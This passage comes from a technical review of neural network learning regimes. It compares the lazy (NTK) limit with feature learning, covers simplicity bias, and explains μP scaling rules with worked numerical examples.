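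With one output, N training examples can determine at most N eigenfunctions. More data lets the network fit patterns with smaller eigenvalues, but it cannot produce a feature that was missing from the initial gradients. Learning abstract relations can therefore take a lot of data. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), a lazy network learns to judge whether two symbols are the same or different, and the number of training symbols it needs grows with the square of the input dimension.

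### Where kernel predictions match real networks

The theory comes with a guarantee only at enormous widths. Zhu has a computer-checked proof that the two-layer network fits its training data exponentially fast while each unit moves by only about 1/√n. For 16 training examples, the proof requires a width of at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

In experiments, much narrower networks behave similarly to their linear approximations. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels (the convolutional equivalent of units) on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear approximation throughout training. In their other tests, the gap between a network and its approximation shrank as the network got wider but grew with more training data.

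Networks also seem to learn in the same order outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks whose features changed, and the networks learned polynomials of image data in the order the kernel formula predicts. So a network is not necessarily lazy just because it learns the smoother of two rules first.

Final accuracy depends more on the architecture. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. The ranges below cover two parameterizations.

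| Architecture | One network | Several networks averaged | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 57–61% | 67–71% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80–81% | 84–85% | 77% |

Fully connected networks match the kernel once the effect of their random initial weights is averaged out, so there is little sign that learned features helped. With pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the final layer, even a single network beats the kernel. Geiger and colleagues similarly found that fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when their features changed.

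The single networks in the table were trained with a small learning rate and no weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues report that large learning rates and weight decay each break the match with the kernel. With weight decay and early stopping, the convolutional network without pooling reached up to 76%, well above its kernel. Because practitioners commonly use such settings, real networks are probably further from the lazy limit than the table suggests.

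### Where they fail

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) introduced the first efficient way to compute the kernel for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, this kernel scored 10% higher than earlier kernels and only 6% lower than the corresponding finite network. But two methods that perform similarly at one amount of data may improve at different rates as the data grows.

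Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran measured that difference in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses and fitted a power law, N^(−β), to the test error, where N is the number of training examples and a larger β means faster improvement with data. The real network had β = 0.307, its infinite-width kernel 0.213, and the kernel computed from the finite network's own initial gradients 0.185. With 100 times as much data, the network's error would fall to about 24% of its original value and the infinite-width kernel's to about 37%. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide also improved faster than the infinite-width kernel, with exponents of 0.276 and 0.279.

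They also held the number of training examples fixed and increased the width, using the parameterization that leads to the lazy limit. Test error first fell and then rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The limit therefore correctly describes very wide networks under this parameterization, but in these experiments those networks had higher test error than networks of intermediate width. The equivalence with the kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and Vyas and colleagues point out that the width of nearly all real networks is much smaller than that number.

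The prediction that training data does not change the kernel fails more directly. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, computed each network's kernel after training, and used each kernel to fit the same 500 examples. Kernels from networks trained on more data did better. In the lazy limit all these kernels would have been identical, so the extra data must have changed the features. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) likewise reports that the kernels of real networks change with both model size and data, and that increasing model size and increasing data have opposite effects inside the network even when they improve performance at similar rates.

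### Why keep the limit as a baseline?

Simon and colleagues conclude that the lazy limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study, because its hidden features do not change. They still value it because it is solvable. Given the kernel and the structure of the data, theorists can accurately predict the average test error for any target function. The kernel also reproduces some behaviour of real networks, including their power-law improvement with more data. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) similarly notes that the kernel replaces the difficult optimization problem of training a network with the much simpler problem of kernel regression.

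Researchers could also use the kernel as a control when studying inductive bias, by computing its prediction for a red circle at several depths and dataset sizes and comparing it with what trained networks do. If both classify the circle by colour, the preference doesn't require learned features, and it may already be present in the untrained network, where Hermann and Lampinen found colour easier to read out than shape. If a trained network classifies it by shape but its initial kernel classifies it by colour, and averaging over many random starts doesn't remove the difference, the lazy limit can't explain that network's preference.

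## How does the learning regime change which solution is found?

The lazy regime comes from how a network is scaled, and width matters only through that scaling, so a narrow network can be lazy and a very wide one can learn features. The regime affects inductive bias because the same architecture can fit the same training data perfectly in both regimes but reach different solutions.

### Laziness without width

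*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any model trained by gradient descent becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough number s. If training has to move the scaled output from 0 to 1 and s is 100, the unscaled output only has to move by 0.01. The weights then stay close to their initial values, and so do the gradients that act as features in the lazy regime.

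A model with a single weight can show this. Let f = s(w² − 1), starting from w = 1, with a label of 1. Training ends at w = √(1 + 1/s), where f equals the label exactly. The gradient of the unscaled output, w² − 1, is 2w. With s = 1, the weight ends at 1.41, so this gradient grows by 41%. With s = 100, the weight ends at 1.005 and the gradient grows by 0.5%.

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues derive a general condition. Training is lazy if

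κ = (distance from initial output to labels) × (curvature) / (gradient)²

is much smaller than 1. The gradient and curvature here are the sizes of the output's first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by s multiplies the curvature by s and the squared gradient by s². If the initial output is zero, κ therefore falls as 1/s.

The same condition explains why scaling the last layer by n^(−1/2) makes a very wide network lazy, while scaling it by 1/n need not. For a two-layer network that multiplies the sum over its n units by a factor b(n), κ is at most of order

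n^(−1/2) + 1/(n · b(n)).

With b(n) = n^(−1/2), both terms of the bound shrink as the network widens. With b(n) = 1/n, the second term stays at 1. Without constants, the bound for a network with 10,000 units is 0.02 in the first case and 1.01 in the second.

Chizat and colleagues also trained widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% with s = 1 to 61.7% with s = 10⁷ for a VGG-11 network, and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. However, the lazy versions correctly classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images, because the linearized problem was hard to optimize. The gap in test accuracy is therefore not due only to a difference in inductive bias.

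Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). They varied the size of the initial weights in a network with 5,000 hidden units and trained every version to 100% training accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Larger initial weights work like a larger s, since multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by 10 multiplies its output by 100. Test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were at most twice their usual size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times their usual size.

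### Where the crossover lies

Geiger and colleagues measured where training changes from one regime to the other. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 images of clothing, varying the width n and the output scale s. Their s multiplies a network whose last layer already has a factor of n^(−1/2). The two-layer network used to introduce s has a factor of 1/n instead, so its output scale corresponds to s√n here.

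When plotted against s√n, the test error curves for different widths had the same shape and changed at the same value of s√n. The amount the kernel changed during training also depended on s√n. The kernel barely changed well above the crossover, but near it the change was about as large as the kernel itself.

The √n comes from the cancellation between the units' contributions, which keeps the unscaled output at about 1 before training. If training changes each contribution by about its own size, all in a useful direction, the output can grow to about √n. The task requires an unscaled output of about 1/s. If this is much smaller than √n, that is, if s√n is much larger than 1, the units hardly need to change.

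Widening a network at a fixed s therefore pushes it toward the lazy regime. With s = 0.01, for example, s√n is 0.1 at a width of 100 and 10 at a width of a million. Geiger and colleagues use this to explain why, at a fixed s, the average of several networks can do best at an intermediate width. It may also explain why Vyas and colleagues saw test error fall and then rise as they widened their networks.

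### Which solution each regime selects

Woodworth and colleagues solved the diagonal linear network exactly, for initial weights of any size. Its output is Σ βᵢxᵢ, and each coefficient comes from two weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

All the weights start at the same size w₀, so the output starts at zero. Suppose again that colour enters at strength 2 and shape at strength 1, and let the target output be 2. The coefficients then have to satisfy

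2β₁ + β₂ = 2,

where β₁ is for colour and β₂ for shape. Infinitely many pairs do, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4).

Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to its current size and to the strength of its input. For this example, the coefficients follow

βᵢ = 2w₀² sinh(νxᵢ),

where ν grows during training until the output reaches the target. The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large.

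If w₀ is large, a small ν is enough. The coefficients then stay in proportion to the input strengths, and the network ends at (0.8, 0.4). This pair has the smallest possible sum of squares, 0.8, compared with 1 for (1, 0).

If w₀ is small, the weights grow exponentially. With w₀ = 0.01, the colour weight u₁ grows about a hundredfold, to 1. The shape weight u₂ grows at half the rate, so it increases only tenfold in the same time, to 0.1. Squaring them gives coefficients of about 1 and 0.01. As w₀ approaches zero, the solution approaches (1, 0). Its absolute values sum to 1, the smallest sum of any solution, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4).

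Solving the equations for several starting sizes shows how gradual the change is:

| Initial weight w₀ | Colour coefficient | Shape coefficient | Shape's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

A preference for a small sum of squared coefficients spreads the output over many inputs, because a small coefficient adds almost nothing to the sum. If the preference is instead for a small sum of absolute values, every unit of coefficient adds the same amount. A unit of coefficient on colour produces twice as much output as a unit on shape, so the solution with the smallest sum uses only colour. In a network with thousands of inputs, this preference sets most coefficients to zero and selects a few features.

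This preference for sparse solutions can greatly reduce the data needed when only a few inputs matter. Woodworth and colleagues explain that if r of d inputs determine the label, learning requires about r log d examples in the small-weight limit and about d in the lazy limit. With 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is roughly 46 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

Their general bounds show that getting close to the sparse limit can require exponentially small initial weights in a two-layer diagonal network. With three or more layers, moderately small weights are enough, though the two limiting solutions stay the same. Very small initial weights also slow the start of training, because the gradients are close to zero. In their experiments with ordinary ReLU networks, the standard initial weights put the network just outside the lazy regime, where test error was already low.

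Woodworth and colleagues found the same dependence on width as Geiger and colleagues. They trained a two-layer linear network to fill in a 10 × 10 table from 60 of its entries. The true table was simple, in that each row was a multiple of the same list of numbers. The regime depended on the size of the network's initial output times the square root of its width. When this product was well below 1, the network found a solution about as simple as the true table. When it was well above 1, the missing entries stayed at their random initial values.

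### What if the layers start at different sizes?

The overall scale does not fully determine the regime. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, studied what happens when one layer starts with larger weights than another. Their simplest network has a single hidden unit,

f(x) = a(w·x).

A network with a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.1 can have the same output as one with a = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 1. But a gradient step changes w in proportion to a, so the direction of w turns at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖. This ratio is 10 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, so w turns 100 times faster in the first.

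Kunin and colleagues call an initialization "upstream" if its output weights are relatively large, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and "downstream" if they are relatively small. With equal learning rates, the imbalance a² − ‖w‖², where a is the output weight and w is the vector of input weights, stays constant throughout training.

In this linear network, training from a strongly upstream initialization is lazy even though the direction of w changes quickly, because the kernel depends mostly on a, which hardly changes. A balanced initialization leads to fast feature learning, while a downstream initialization leads to lazy training at first and feature learning later.

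A ReLU network behaves differently because the direction of w also determines which inputs activate the unit. From an upstream start with small overall scale, the units quickly change which inputs they respond to, so the kernel changes even though the weights move very little. A network whose weights move little is therefore not necessarily lazy. Kunin and colleagues report that upstream starts reduced the data needed to learn a hierarchical task and shortened the delay before grokking, in which a network that has already fitted its training data suddenly begins to do well on test data.

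A network can also learn features without selecting a few inputs. If the one-unit linear network starts near zero, Kunin and colleagues' formula gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares for both balanced and upstream starts. With the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, both would end at (0.8, 0.4), even though only the balanced network learns features. Colour and shape share the multiplier a in this network, whereas each input in the diagonal network has its own weights, which can grow at their own rate. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) similarly argues that the feature-learning regime covers many kinds of learning with different inductive biases.

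### Is more feature learning always better?

The effect of the learning regime seems to depend on the architecture and the data. The contrast Geiger and colleagues found between fully connected and convolutional networks had exceptions. Fully connected networks did slightly better with feature learning on a version of the digits reduced to the ten directions along which they vary most. For convolutional networks, neither regime was clearly better on images of clothing.

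These experiments used 10,000 training images and merged the original classes at random into two groups. Classes grouped at random may have no useful feature in common, which could put feature learning at a disadvantage. Woodworth and colleagues found the opposite result for a fully connected network on MNIST, but they used all 60,000 training images, the original ten classes and only one hidden layer. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result. The amount of data may matter, since Geiger and colleagues cite later work in which the error of a convolutional network on MNIST fell with the number of training images N as N^(−1/2) with feature learning and as N^(−1/3) in the lazy regime.

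More recent work suggests that an intermediate amount of feature learning is often best. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) trained a VGG network and three ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They varied the output multiplier and the learning rate together, ran each setting three times, and compared only settings in which every run reached 99% training accuracy. Every network did best at an intermediate multiplier. In one of them, test accuracy rose from 53.57% at the usual multiplier of 1 to 59.76% at 1/16, so the usual setting had too little feature learning. Accuracy fell when they reduced the multiplier below its best value.

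Yeom and colleagues explain the fall with a two-layer ReLU network that separates two noisy clusters. When its initial weights are small, the hidden units turn toward the average training example of their class before the loss has fallen much. With limited data, this average contains noise. If it points 20 degrees away from the true direction of the class and the units finish within 5 degrees of it, the classifier is at least 15 degrees off. They call this over-alignment. With larger initial weights, the classifier might finish anywhere within 40 degrees of the average, a range that includes the true direction but also many worse ones that fit the noise in individual examples.

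With abundant data, the average points in the right direction, so over-alignment disappears and the theory predicts that the strongest feature learning works best. It also predicts that the best multiplier falls as the network widens or the training set grows, and results from five-layer convolutional networks were consistent with this. A multiplier chosen for a small network could therefore leave a larger one with too little feature learning. The theory relies on an upper bound on the error and on strong assumptions about the training data. The experiments left out data augmentation and weight decay, so the best multiplier could differ in ordinary practice.

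### What happens to an easy shortcut?

In the diagonal network, more feature learning increases reliance on colour. Changing a red square to a red circle reverses the sign of the shape input, so the output becomes 2β₁ − β₂. This is 1.2 in the lazy limit and 2 in the sparse limit, where it equals the output for a red square. The network relies more on colour because the colour input is stronger. Hermann and colleagues use the term availability for properties like this, which make a model use a feature more than its predictive value justifies.

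The result reverses if the shortcut consists of many weak cues. Suppose shape has strength 1 and ten texture cues, each with strength 0.5, also predict the label. In the lazy limit, each cue's share of the output is proportional to its squared strength, so texture supplies 71% and shape 29%. The sparse limit uses only shape, the strongest single input.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that very wide ReLU networks trained in the feature-learning regime can ignore all but one easy input. In the paper's data, a threshold on the easy input separates the two classes. Other inputs also separate them, but only nonlinearly; for example, an input might be 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network's output depends only on the easy input.

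Lazy training doesn't remove simplicity bias. Morwani and colleagues also find it in the lazy regime, though for a much narrower kind of dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also derives a simplicity bias for the fixed kernel, under the assumption that separate weights process the core and spurious features.

Adding units may not help a feature-learning network learn a second cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study two-layer networks with very small initial weights. Early in training, the units that matter cluster around a few directions, which the data determine regardless of the network's width. Once there are enough units to cover all these directions, widening the network mostly adds duplicate units. On data with an XOR-like pattern, the simplicity bias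 gets stronger as the loss approaches zero, provided that a four-unit network converges as it does in their simulations. They suggest that features learned midway through training may transfer better to new tasks, and their experiments on images that pair a digit with a photograph support this.

In realistic images, the easy feature can be one that nobody intended the network to use. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) describes a network with five hidden layers that was trained on 40,000 photographs of faces to detect lipstick but relied on pixels around the eyes. The paper argues that feature learning reinforces such features.

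Feature learning can also favour an abstract rule when recognizing individual inputs doesn't help. In the same-or-different task in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, the same symbols appear in both matching and non-matching pairs. The feature-learning network develops some hidden units that apply the same weights v to both symbols, and others that apply v to one symbol and −v to the other. When both symbols are z, the units with opposite weights receive v·z − v·z = 0 and switch off, even if z was not in the training data. The network needed far fewer training symbols than a lazy one, and its accuracy did not depend on the input dimension.

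These results suggest that feature learning makes a network rely more on a shortcut when the shortcut is one strong feature, and less when the alternative to the abstract rule is many weak cues or memorized cases. One could test this directly by training the same network at many values of s√n, all to the same training loss, and counting how often it labels red circles by colour.

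## How can a network be widened without changing what it learns?

An engineer can widen a network without making it lazier by shrinking its output weights and adjusting each layer's learning rate. Geiger and colleagues found that the learning regime depends on s√n, where s is the output scale and n is the width, so s has to shrink as 1/√n to keep the regime the same. The maximal update parameterization (μP) extends this idea to every layer. Under μP, sufficiently wide networks seem to learn nearly the same function, at least for a fixed amount of training. If so, widening alone can't keep changing what a network prefers to learn.

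### Deriving the rules

Liu and Gu (2026) list three requirements for μP in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*. Every hidden value should stay about the same size as the network widens, the output should not grow with width, and training should change all the weights as much as it can without diverging. Each layer's features then change by about the same amount at any width.

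Take a network with two hidden layers of n units:

h₁ = W₁x

h₂ = W₂φ(h₁)

f = w₃·φ(h₂).

The image x has d pixels, and d stays the same when the network widens. W₁ holds the input weights, W₂ the hidden weights and w₃ the output weights.

The rules follow from how sums grow with the number of terms. A sum of n terms of size 1 has size about √n if their signs are random and n if their signs all agree. The initial weights produce sums whose terms have random signs, while training produces sums whose terms mostly agree in sign.

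The initial hidden weights keep their usual variance of 1/n. Each value in h₁ is a sum over d pixels, so the input weights need a variance of 1/d, whatever the width.

A training step changes the weight from unit j to unit i by an amount proportional to φ(h₁ⱼ), the activity of unit j. When the same image passes through the network again, that change is multiplied by φ(h₁ⱼ), so its contribution to unit i is proportional to φ(h₁ⱼ)², which is never negative. The n contributions to unit i therefore add up instead of cancelling. For h₂ to change by about 1, each hidden weight should change by only about 1/n.

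The standard initial size of the output weights, 1/√n, is too large if the features are to change by about 1 during training. When the output is too low, training raises the features with positive output weights and lowers those with negative ones, so all n changes raise the output. The output weights must therefore be about 1/n in size to keep the output from growing with width. At the standard size, which is √n times larger, the output avoids growing with width only if the features barely change, which is the lazy regime. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that μP and the NTK parameterization both give the intermediate layers an initial size of 1/√n and differ in the last layer.

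Training should also change each output weight by about 1/n, because those changes add up over n units, and each input weight by about 1, because those changes add up over only d pixels. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of gradient size, so its learning rate should stay constant as n grows for the input weights and scale as 1/n for the hidden and output weights. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rules for Adam.

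Gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient. In a network of width n with output weights of size 1/n, the gradients are about 1/n for the input and hidden weights and about 1 for the output weights. The learning rates therefore have to scale as n for the input weights, 1 for the hidden weights and 1/n for the output weights.

The table gives values for the input, hidden and output weights, in that order. For the learning rates, it shows only how each depends on width.

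| | Standard | NTK | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/d, 1/n, 1/n | 1, 1, 1 | 1/d, 1/n, 1/n² |
| Multiplier | 1, 1, 1 | 1/√d, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1, 1 |
| Learning rate, gradient descent | one rate for all layers, at most 1/n in the usual theory | 1, 1, 1 | n, 1, 1/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | one rate for all layers, retuned at each width | outside the original theory | 1, 1/n, 1/n |

Other versions of μP give the same training. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) describes one for gradient descent. Every weight starts with a variance of 1, the multipliers are 1/√d, 1/√n and 1/n, and all layers share a learning rate proportional to n. This version is the NTK parameterization with the output scale s set to 1/√n and a larger learning rate to make up for the smaller gradients.

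### Are there other ways to take the limit?

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of scalings in which powers of the width set each layer's multiplier, initial weights and learning rate. Their mathematical framework, Tensor Programs, tracks how large each quantity in a network becomes as the width goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues' summary of the result, every scaling that neither explodes nor leaves the network's output unchanged during training leads to a limit in which the features either stay fixed or evolve.

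In this classification, no single learning rate works well for the standard parameterization. If the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the output explodes after one step of gradient descent. If it shrinks as 1/n or faster, the network ends up in the lazy regime. μP avoids both outcomes by treating the layers differently.

### From 256 units to 4,096

Suppose an engineer has tuned a network with 256 units per layer and found that the best Adam learning rate is 0.001 for every layer. Widening the network to 4,096 units per layer multiplies its width by 16. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every hidden unit has an activity of 1 and that all the changes add up without cancelling.

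| Under μP | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial size of a hidden weight | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Initial size of an output weight | 0.0039 | 0.00024 |
| Learning rate, input weights | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, hidden and output weights | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Change in a value of h₂ when the hidden weights take one step | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Change in the output that results | 0.256 | 0.256 |

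If the engineer left the hidden learning rate at 0.001, the value in h₂ would change by 4.1 in the wider network. If the output weights started at the standard size of 1/√n, a change of 0.256 in every feature would move the output by 4.1 at width 256 and by 16.4 at width 4,096.

One step moves a hidden weight by 1.6% of its initial size in the narrow network and by 0.4% in the wide one. Individual weights move relatively less as the network widens, as they do in the lazy regime, but the features change by the same amount at both widths.

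With plain gradient descent, the engineer would multiply the input learning rate by 16, leave the hidden rate alone and divide the output rate by 16.

### A condition on whole matrices

The same rules have a shorter form, which Greg Yang and co-authors introduced in 2023 and Gupta and colleagues use to extend μP to more optimizers. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the weights W and each update ΔW should both satisfy

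spectral norm ∝ √(n_out / n_in).

A vector of n_in values, each of size 1, has length √n_in. Stretching it by √(n_out/n_in) gives it length √n_out, which is the length of a vector of n_out values of size 1. So if every layer meets the condition, the features and their changes stay about 1 in size throughout the network.

In the example, the initial hidden matrix has a spectral norm of about 2 at either width. At a width of 4,096, the entries of the first update are 250 times smaller than the initial weights. But the update's spectral norm is 0.256, only about 8 times smaller, because its entries line up with the activity of the units, while the initial weights are random. Comparing individual weights therefore greatly understates how much an update changes the features.

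Gupta and colleagues note that this argument assumes that updates don't happen to cancel the existing weights or features, that the nonlinearity doesn't change the typical size of its inputs, and that the batch size stays fixed as the network widens. They call the last assumption a limitation because larger models usually train more efficiently with larger batches.

### Do networks of different widths learn the same function?

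μP keeps the amount of feature learning constant, but that doesn't guarantee that the features themselves stay the same. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this by training μP networks of many widths on the same data in the same order. In their main experiments, the networks saw little or no repeated data, so they had hardly any opportunity to memorize examples.

Sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical loss curves, but the width required depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a collection of 5 million small images, residual networks with 128 channels behaved like much wider ones for one pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks needed about 512 channels to agree closely over four passes with heavily altered copies of the images. Transformers that filled in missing words in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of around 4,000 to agree closely over one pass.

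Networks with the same loss can still give different answers, so their outputs on individual test images and missing words were also compared. As width increased, these outputs got steadily closer to those of the widest network, and the difference between each width and the next shrank.

The hidden layers converged too. In the residual networks, training changed the distribution of unit values from a bell curve to a quite different shape, which was much the same at every width. As the networks widened, they also became more consistent in which inputs they represented as similar, and the transformers attended to similar positions in the text. Even the short-term jumps in the loss caused by a high learning rate and small batches matched across widths early in training.

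This agreement depends on the parameterization. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues set up μP and NTK networks to behave identically at width 128, then widened both. As the NTK networks got wider, they trained more slowly and their kernels matched the task less well. The μP networks trained slightly faster as they widened, and they approached their limit at smaller widths.

#### Where narrow networks fall behind

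On ImageNet and in language modelling, a narrow network's loss followed that of the wider networks for a while and then fell behind. The wider the network, the later this happened. After two passes through ImageNet or one through Wikitext-103, the training loss closely fitted

loss = C n^(−β) + D,

where D is the loss an infinitely wide network would reach. The good fit suggests that the networks are approaching a limit. But the exponent β varied with the task and was well away from 1, the value that theories of small corrections to the infinite network predict. Those theories therefore don't describe the later stages of training well.

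Some of a narrow network's disadvantage comes from noise introduced by its random initial weights. When Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues removed this noise by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks, the average still had a higher loss than one wide network, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Geiger and colleagues had found that averaging worked about as well as widening, but their wider networks were also becoming lazier.

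A small experiment in the lazy regime suggests that the remaining gap comes from differences in the patterns that make up each network's kernel. Networks of different widths learned a quadratic function, and averaging their kernels over random starts removed the noise. The eigenvalues, which set how fast each pattern is learned, were almost the same at every width. But in narrow networks, more of the target function lay in patterns with small eigenvalues, so the function took longer to learn. The kernels of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m showed a similar difference.

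A narrow network therefore tends to learn slightly different functions from a wide one, and the difference isn't just noise that averaging would remove. However, the effect in the small experiment could be weaker with strong feature learning.

Repeated data complicated the results. When networks trained many times on a subset of 200,000 images, their behaviour on the training set did not converge even at large widths, though their test performance did. In another experiment, where half of the 50,000 training images had noisy labels, some averages of narrower networks did better on test images than averages of wider ones.

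### What later tests have found

The most widely tested prediction of μP is that a learning rate tuned on a small network can be reused, with the right scaling, on a large one. This is called hyperparameter transfer, and it held in several studies from 2025 and 2026. Gupta and colleagues derived scaling rules for six optimizers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same as they widened small language models. The required scaling depends on the optimizer. Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at a time, needs no learning-rate correction for width.

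Liu and Gu tested μP on Gated Delta Networks, language models that replace standard attention with a memory matrix that they update at each token. The best learning rate transferred across widths under μP, with both SGD and AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, but not under the standard parameterization. The usual μP table was not enough, because the weights that control how much of the memory to keep or overwrite needed a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, and some single-number parameters needed one proportional to √n. They also report earlier work in which the usual μP rules and the spectral condition both failed for Mamba, another recurrent language model. The requirements behind μP may be general, but engineers have to work out the rules again for each new type of layer.

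Transfer is weaker evidence than agreement between predictions. Two networks can have the same best learning rate and still prefer different functions.

### What convergence would mean for inductive bias

Suppose again that the training images show only red squares and blue circles. If μP networks converge with width, their output for a red circle should approach a fixed value as they widen. If the gap between a network's output and the infinite-width output shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the width, then widening from 256 to 4,096 units closes three-quarters of the gap. Any further widening could change the output by at most a third as much as that step did.

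This prediction needs a separate test because Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues compared outputs on ordinary held-out data, where different cues usually indicate the same answer. The networks' similar hidden representations make them less likely to disagree about red circles, but a small difference in how the output layer uses two features could still make them disagree.

Simon and colleagues describe a broader idea that many theorists already rely on, the Discretization Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid of points. If so, a finite size would save computation but usually make performance worse. They say that the hypothesis is neither precise nor proven, and that it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. The noisy-label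 result may be an example of such a benefit, but it comes from one kind of artificial data, and stopping training earlier might well have helped the wide networks as much.

The convergence results also assume a fixed amount of training. Developers usually train larger language models on more data, and the width needed for convergence rises with training time. A family of models could therefore keep getting wider without getting close to its infinite-width limit. Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists may need limits in which model size and data grow together. An infinitely large model can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so a limit with fixed data doesn't capture how loss depends on model size.

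If language models already behave like infinitely wide ones, a continued shift toward abstract features would have to come from something other than width, such as depth or data. But models needed a width of around 4,000 to behave this way on Wikitext-103 alone, so many of the models researchers have compared may still be narrow enough for width to matter.

### Can wide networks learn features without μP?

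Networks in the standard parameterization learn features too, even though infinite-width theory predicts they will be either lazy or unstable. In practice, their best learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n, where n is the width, much more slowly than the 1/n that the theory allows. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) had already noted that the learning rates in infinite-width theories did not match the ones people used.

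*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) found that finite networks can train at learning rates that would make their infinite-width linear approximations diverge. They can recover from an unstable start because the curvature of the loss falls during training. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple linear network in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* and concluded that this effect can't explain why such large learning rates remain stable as width increases.

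Their own explanation is that the loss function determines whether training stays stable as the outputs grow with width. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is f − y, the output minus the label. If the output grows with width, so does the gradient, and training diverges. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which first converts the outputs into probabilities between 0 and 1. The gradient is then the difference between a probability and a label, which is at most 1 in size, so the raw outputs can grow without limit while training stays stable.

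Haas and colleagues prove that if the learning rate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width, the features in each hidden layer after the first change by the same amount at any width. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096 units, the learning rate falls by a factor of 4, instead of 16 under 1/n scaling, and the change in the raw outputs grows by a factor of 4. In experiments with gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n for deep fully connected networks and GPT-style language models trained with cross-entropy. It fell roughly as 1/n for the fully connected networks when they were trained with squared error.

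How the best learning rate changes with width also depends on the optimizer and architecture. With Adam, it fell about as fast as 1/n for deep fully connected networks. For transformers, it fell roughly as 1/√n, but faster when Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale factors from the normalization layers.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, also observed feature learning in the standard parameterization. They trained finite networks with added random noise, and the networks' gradients moved away from their initial values instead of staying fixed as in the lazy regime.

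Standard networks can therefore learn features at large widths, but what they learn may still change with width. Haas and colleagues show that as a network widens, its first layer's features change less during training, while its raw outputs grow larger. They suggest that this growth may partly explain why neural networks are often overconfident. The choice between squared error and cross-entropy also affected accuracy more under the standard parameterization than under μP. For these reasons, they still recommend μP's learning rates when widening a network.

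A popular compromise combines standard initial weights with μP's layer-by-layer learning rates. It has worked well for language models, but Haas and colleagues found that on image datasets its best learning rate fell as networks got wider.

### How much of the work does weight decay do?

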